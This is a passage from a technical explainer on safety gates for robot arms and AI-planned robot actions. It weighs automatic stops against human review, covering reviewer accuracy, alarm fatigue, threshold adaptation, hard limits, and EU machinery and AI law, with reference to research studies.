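| Reviews | 0 | 0 | 112 |

The reviewer rescues about 60 good trials but releases 4 or 5 real failures, which nearly doubles the number of failures the system misses. That is about 13 good trials rescued for each failure released, so if a missed failure is more than about 13 times as bad as a false rejection, this reviewer does more harm than good, even if the review takes no time.

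Review time can also cancel the benefit. In the earlier example of a trial stopped partway through, a false rejection wasted 50 seconds and stopping a real failure saved 30. With those values, automatic stops lose about 1,980 seconds per 1,000 trials compared with having no gate. With review, the gate saves about 880 seconds, before counting the time that the reviews take. Reviews are better than automatic stops if each uses less than about 26 seconds, but better than having no gate only if each uses less than about 8. The arm also waits during a review, so if robot time and human time are equally valuable, the reviewer has only about four seconds to decide before the gate stops saving time.

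The nine-in-ten figure is an assumption and may be optimistic. The good trials that a gate stops tend to look bad, and a reviewer who sees the same camera image may make the same mistake. Engineers can measure a reviewer's accuracy by adding recorded shadow-mode trials with known outcomes to the review queue. With 100 such trials, they could estimate an accuracy of 90% to within about six percentage points.

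Stops can also arrive faster than one person can review them. Suppose one reviewer looks after eight arms, and a trial and a review each take 30 seconds on average. Each arm needs a review about once in every 4.5 minutes of running. If the times vary randomly, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 38 seconds before the review begins, even though the reviewer is busy only 71% of the time. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) proposes sharing such work between remote and local operators according to their skills, past performance and workload.

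A reviewer overseeing eight robot arms may be slow to notice that one gate has begun to reject everything, because its stops are mixed with those from the other arms. A simple counter of consecutive stops on each arm would detect this better. At a normal stop rate of 11%, the chance of five stops in a row anywhere in 1,000 trials is only about 1.5%, if stops are independent. A person would still have to find out whether the gate or the robot had changed.

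### Before the action, after the stop or later

Approval before an action means the robot waits until a person accepts its proposal. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an operator checks the robot's estimate of a bolt's position before the arm moves. To test what happens if this check fails, the team added an error of about 4 cm and assumed that the operator overlooked it. The operator noticed the problem once the arm was moving, stopped the arm and finished the job by remote control. The team presents this as evidence that operators have the tools they need, but cautions that it doesn't show how effective their interventions are.

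At ten seconds per review, a person would need 2.8 hours to approve all 1,000 of the picking arm's trials, but 19 minutes to review only the 112 stops.

Review after an automatic stop needs less attention, but it works only if the stop is harmless. A robot arm can usually hold still above a table, but stopping is riskier for the robot in *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026), which steers a guidewire through blood vessels. Its failure predictors detected at least 99.3% of failures in simulation, but on a physical test bench the predicted risk also rose during successful runs and often crossed the 50% warning threshold. The team made persistent high risk trigger automatic withdrawal of the wire, but the paper says this does not establish that withdrawal is safe or helpful. It recommends that, for now, an operator enable and supervise automatic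 withdrawal.

A periodic audit reviews logged decisions afterward. It can't change the outcome of a trial, but reviewers can take their time and the robot doesn't have to wait for them. Reviewing 30 of the picking arm's 112 stops for 30 seconds each would take 15 minutes. To estimate false rejections, the audit also needs trials from shadow mode or random releases.

### How earlier systems used people

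Early systems that combined failure prediction with human help were mainly meant to train policies. In *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) trained a network to distinguish a person's demonstrations from the policy's own behaviour. FIRE predicts a failure if the network's output, which ranges from 0 to 1, stays below 0.5 for β time steps in a row. The simulated arm then halts, and a person says whether it was going to fail.

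| Person's response | What happens next | Change to β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with the alarm | The person steers the arm to a state from which the policy can finish | None |
| Disagrees | The policy continues | Rises by 1, so alarms become rarer |
| Stops the arm when no alarm has sounded | The person takes control | Falls by 3, so alarms become more common |

Under this rule, β stops drifting when people reject about three alarms for every missed failure they have to catch. The ratio would be the same for dropped cups and collisions unless engineers changed the step sizes. Ablett and colleagues chose a larger step for missed failures because a miss either lets the robot fail or forces the person to react quickly, while a false alarm only requires the person to let the robot continue.

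Human review provides only some of the missing labels. If the reviewer rejects an alarm, the trial continues and its outcome can show whether they were right. If the reviewer agrees with the alarm, they take over, and nobody finds out whether the policy would have succeeded.

With FIRE, policies reached success rates above 80% on three simulated tasks, each within 50 minutes of running time. The failure predictions were better than chance in most cases, but they did not consistently improve with more data. The predictions could also be slow. On one task, Ablett and colleagues expected most alarms to be right only if β was at least 50 steps, or five seconds of an eight-second trial. They limit the method to slow tasks in which the arm can safely halt, and they did not measure how accurate the person's answers were.

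In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) asked less of the person at each alarm. Their system simulates 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and checks whether they look unfamiliar or likely to fail. An alarm calls a person to watch the robot, and that person decides whether to take over. A false alarm therefore takes some of that person's attention but doesn't have to stop the trial.

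The failure labels come from the moments just before a person intervened in earlier trials, so the robot doesn't have to fail for them to be collected. This is useful when failures are dangerous. But the labels depend on the supervisor's judgment, and a nervous supervisor would train the monitor to raise false alarms.

The paper's direct test of the monitor has the same limitation, because it compares alarms with a person's interventions. The monitor and the person agreed on 21% to 32% of the time steps that either one marked as failure, depending on the task. This measures how well the monitor matches the person's judgment and doesn't give a false-rejection rate.

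The evidence that such monitoring helps is better. In the final round on two real tasks, the human-robot team succeeded in 93% and 83% of trials, compared with 58% and 70% using an older method, ThriftyDAgger, with a similar number of interventions. But only one person took part in each task, so the results may not hold for other supervisors.

### Thresholds that follow the supervisor

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, extended this approach to many tasks at once. Their system, Sirius-Fleet, also changes its threshold for unfamiliar scenes as the robot needs less help. If x is the share of the time that the robot runs without human control, then

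threshold percentile = 95.2 − 17.7 × e^(−3.2x)

The percentile refers to distances measured on validation data. When x is 0, the threshold is at the 77.5th percentile, so the monitor flags about 22% of ordinary states. At x = 0.5 it flags about 8%, and at x = 1 about 5%. (The printed formula uses the human's share of control, which would make the monitor stricter as the robot improved. The paper's text and graph both describe the opposite.)

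In the third round, 96% of trials succeeded with human help, both in simulation and on a real arm. The policy alone succeeded in 40% of trials in simulation and 72% on the real arm. The study had only five operators, and the first round needed full human supervision because the team had not yet trained a monitor. The robot also failed far more often than the picking arm, so there were many real failures for the alarms to detect.

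Adjusting a threshold to the supervisor's behaviour could make a gate less sensitive when the supervisor is inattentive. The formulas imply this risk, but these experiments did not test it. If a tired supervisor stops intervening, the data look the same as if the robot no longer needed help, and Sirius-Fleet would respond by flagging fewer states. In FIRE, each alarm dismissed out of habit raises β by one. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) proposed a similar scheme, in which a model learns from the alerts operators dismiss and suppresses similar ones. Engineers who use such a scheme should check dismissed alarms against real outcomes before letting the dismissals change the threshold.

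### Blocking an action without ending the task

A blocked action doesn't have to go to a person. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, studied robots whose planner is a general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three gates, all using a fast model that returns a safety score, check the planner's work:

- The task gate checks the instruction before planning begins and can end the task.
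- The action gate checks each proposed action before the robot starts it.
- The commit gate pauses a longer movement just before the gripper opens or the robot pours something.

After a rejection by the action gate or the commit gate, the planner observes the scene again and proposes something else. Neither gate can end the task, because Zhu and colleagues do not consider the fast models accurate enough to make that decision. The more capable planner can still end it.

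In simulation with GPT-6 Astra as the planner, LEASH reduced the share of runs with actual or potential harm from 11.2% to zero. Safe success rose slightly, from 79.0% to 80.8%, and running time increased by less than 4%. LEASH also gave the planner a written safety policy that the original system lacked, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gates.

The study reports that the action and commit gates were 98% to 100% accurate, measured only on actions they had approved. The refused actions have no labels, so the false-rejection rate is unknown.

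Other results suggest that false rejections still matter when the planner can try again. On tasks with several rounds of instructions, adding LEASH lowered GPT-6 Astra's safe success rate from 67% to 49%, although GPT-6 Astra caused no harm without it. Replacing the gate model with a more accurate one raised overall safe success from 81% to 88%, with no harm in either case, but each check took about 12 seconds instead of 1.5 to 2.

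On a physical arm, four planners completed 11 of 13 tasks safely with LEASH and caused no harm. With or without the gates, no planner completed the other two tasks, both of which involved a mannequin's hand. This is close to rejecting everything near a person, and the harm rate alone would not reveal it. A human reviewer might notice the pattern, but the study did not test this. When a planner asked for clarification or permission, it always received the same scripted reply, which could not override a gate.

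### What supervisors do with alarms

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about people. Twenty participants supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking the labels of objects the robot had detected. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions, one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed thresholds and one with learned alerts. The learned system sent an alert when it predicted that the robot would make little progress alone and that help would be useful.

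| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

Multiplying the averages gives about eight useful alerts per session with fixed thresholds and seven with the learned system. Alerts that did not lead to useful help fell from about nine to four, which accounts for most of the reduction. The learned alerts also produced the lowest workload, but the differences in trust were not statistically significant.

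Alerts in this study didn't stop the robot, so an unhelpful alert is not quite a false rejection. The ten-minute sessions were too short to show what happens after hours of false alarms. The evidence on alarm fatigue comes mostly from other fields. *Veritas-RPM* (2026), a paper on remote patient monitoring, cites non-actionable alert rates that often exceed 70% and studies of clinical decision support in which staff in some settings overrode more than 90% of alerts. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the "cry wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms make people respond more slowly and less often.

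The picking arm could easily reach such rates. When it fails on 5% of trials, about 60% of the gate's stops are false. If the arm improved to a 1% failure rate, 89% of the same gate's stops would be false. A reviewer who released every stopped trial without looking would then be right 89% of the time, and the gate would prevent no failures.

People can also trust an automated system too much. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment outside robotics, participants followed automated advice on 68% of the trials in which it was wrong. They followed it only slightly more often, 75% of the time, on a set of trials in which doing so roughly halved their average error.

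If the picking arm's reviewer agreed with the gate at these rates, the reviewer would overturn about 22 of the 67 false rejections but also release about 11 of the 45 real failures. This reviewer would rescue only two good trials for each failure released, compared with 13 for the reviewer who is right nine times in ten. The percentages come from a different task, so they do not predict how robot supervisors would behave, but the comparison shows that the value of review depends strongly on the reviewer.

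Supervisors also intervene when nothing is wrong. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018) steered robots away from states that look dangerous to people but are not, which significantly reduced the number of false positives in its user study. Experience also affects when supervisors intervene. According to *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices tended to wait for obvious signs such as a stationary robot, while experts gave the robot more time and stepped in when it was inefficient or failing. A gate trained on interventions therefore also learns supervisors' false alarms and differences in timing.

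None of these studies compares automatic stops with reviewed stops on the same robot and counts both false rejections and missed failures. The claim that review improves a robot's gate overall therefore still depends on an assumed reviewer accuracy. Measured evidence supports a narrower claim, that well-timed requests for help can improve a robot's performance and reduce its supervisor's workload.

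### Which form suits which hazard

| Hazard | Example on the picking arm | Suitable arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | The arm is about to hit a shelf | Automatic stop, then a check before restarting, with later audits |
| Slow and reversible | The gripper is likely to miss a cup | Automatic retry or no gate, with later audits |
| Slow to develop, costly and irreversible | The gripper is about to release a glass bottle in the wrong place | Hold still and ask for approval before the gripper opens |

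People respond too slowly to fast hazards. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the robot took 11 to 14 seconds on average to resume effective exploration after an alert, while the drone described earlier needed its alarm half a second before a collision. Even an attentive supervisor may choose to wait. One participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* left a stuck robot alone for 10 to 20 seconds because it sometimes freed itself.

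Once the arm has stopped, a person has time to decide whether it should restart, but may not decide accurately enough. In the earlier figures for separate failure types, collision alarms stopped 38 good trials and 4 real collisions, and each false alarm wasted 180 seconds. A reviewer who is right nine times in ten would restart about 34 of the good trials, saving 6,156 seconds, but would also let an average of 0.4 collisions happen. If a collision is as bad as losing more than about 4.3 hours, these restarts do more harm than good, even before counting the reviewer's time. In that case, the reviewer needs a safer option than letting the arm continue, such as backing it away, moving the obstacle or restarting at low speed.

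Human review of a slow, reversible error usually takes longer than recovering from the error. For example, a missed grasp might lead to a ten-second retry, while a review takes 30 seconds. The arm can retry on its own and call a person only after several failures, provided that the person can do something the arm cannot.

Human approval is most useful when the robot can wait safely and the next action cannot be undone. The commit gate in LEASH runs at the right moment for this, just before the gripper opens, and engineers could send its refusals to a person instead of the planner. If most refusals were wrong, the reviews would still cause needless delays, but the bottle would stay in the gripper during each review.

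### Keeping hard limits separate

A learned gate should not replace force limits, speed limits or an emergency stop, and a reviewer who releases a trial should not be able to switch them off. These protections have to work even when the gate's score is wrong, its camera fails or the reviewer is careless.

In physical tests by Zhu and colleagues, two of the weaker planners struck the tabletop, and one also hit the wrist camera. Part of the harm came from unstable movement rather than from a decision the gates could recognise as unsafe. A force limit can react to such an impact regardless of the planned action. Under LEASH's instructions to the planner, hardware stops still apply after the gates approve an action.

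Hard limits can also be wrong, as the misplaced forbidden zone described earlier shows, so engineers should test them on successful trials too. They should log stops triggered by hard limits separately from those triggered by the gate. Otherwise a badly set force limit could make the gate's false-rejection rate look high, and engineers might loosen the gate's threshold instead of correcting the force limit.

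European law also distinguishes stopping a machine from restarting it. Under the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006, releasing an emergency stop may only make a restart possible, not trigger one. After other stoppages, a machine in automatic mode may restart without human intervention if this does not create a hazard. An automatic retry after a predicted missed grasp could therefore be acceptable, but not an automatic restart after someone has pressed the emergency stop.

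The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to override its output and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act does not require a person to approve every action, and it sets no acceptable false-rejection rate for a robot's gate.
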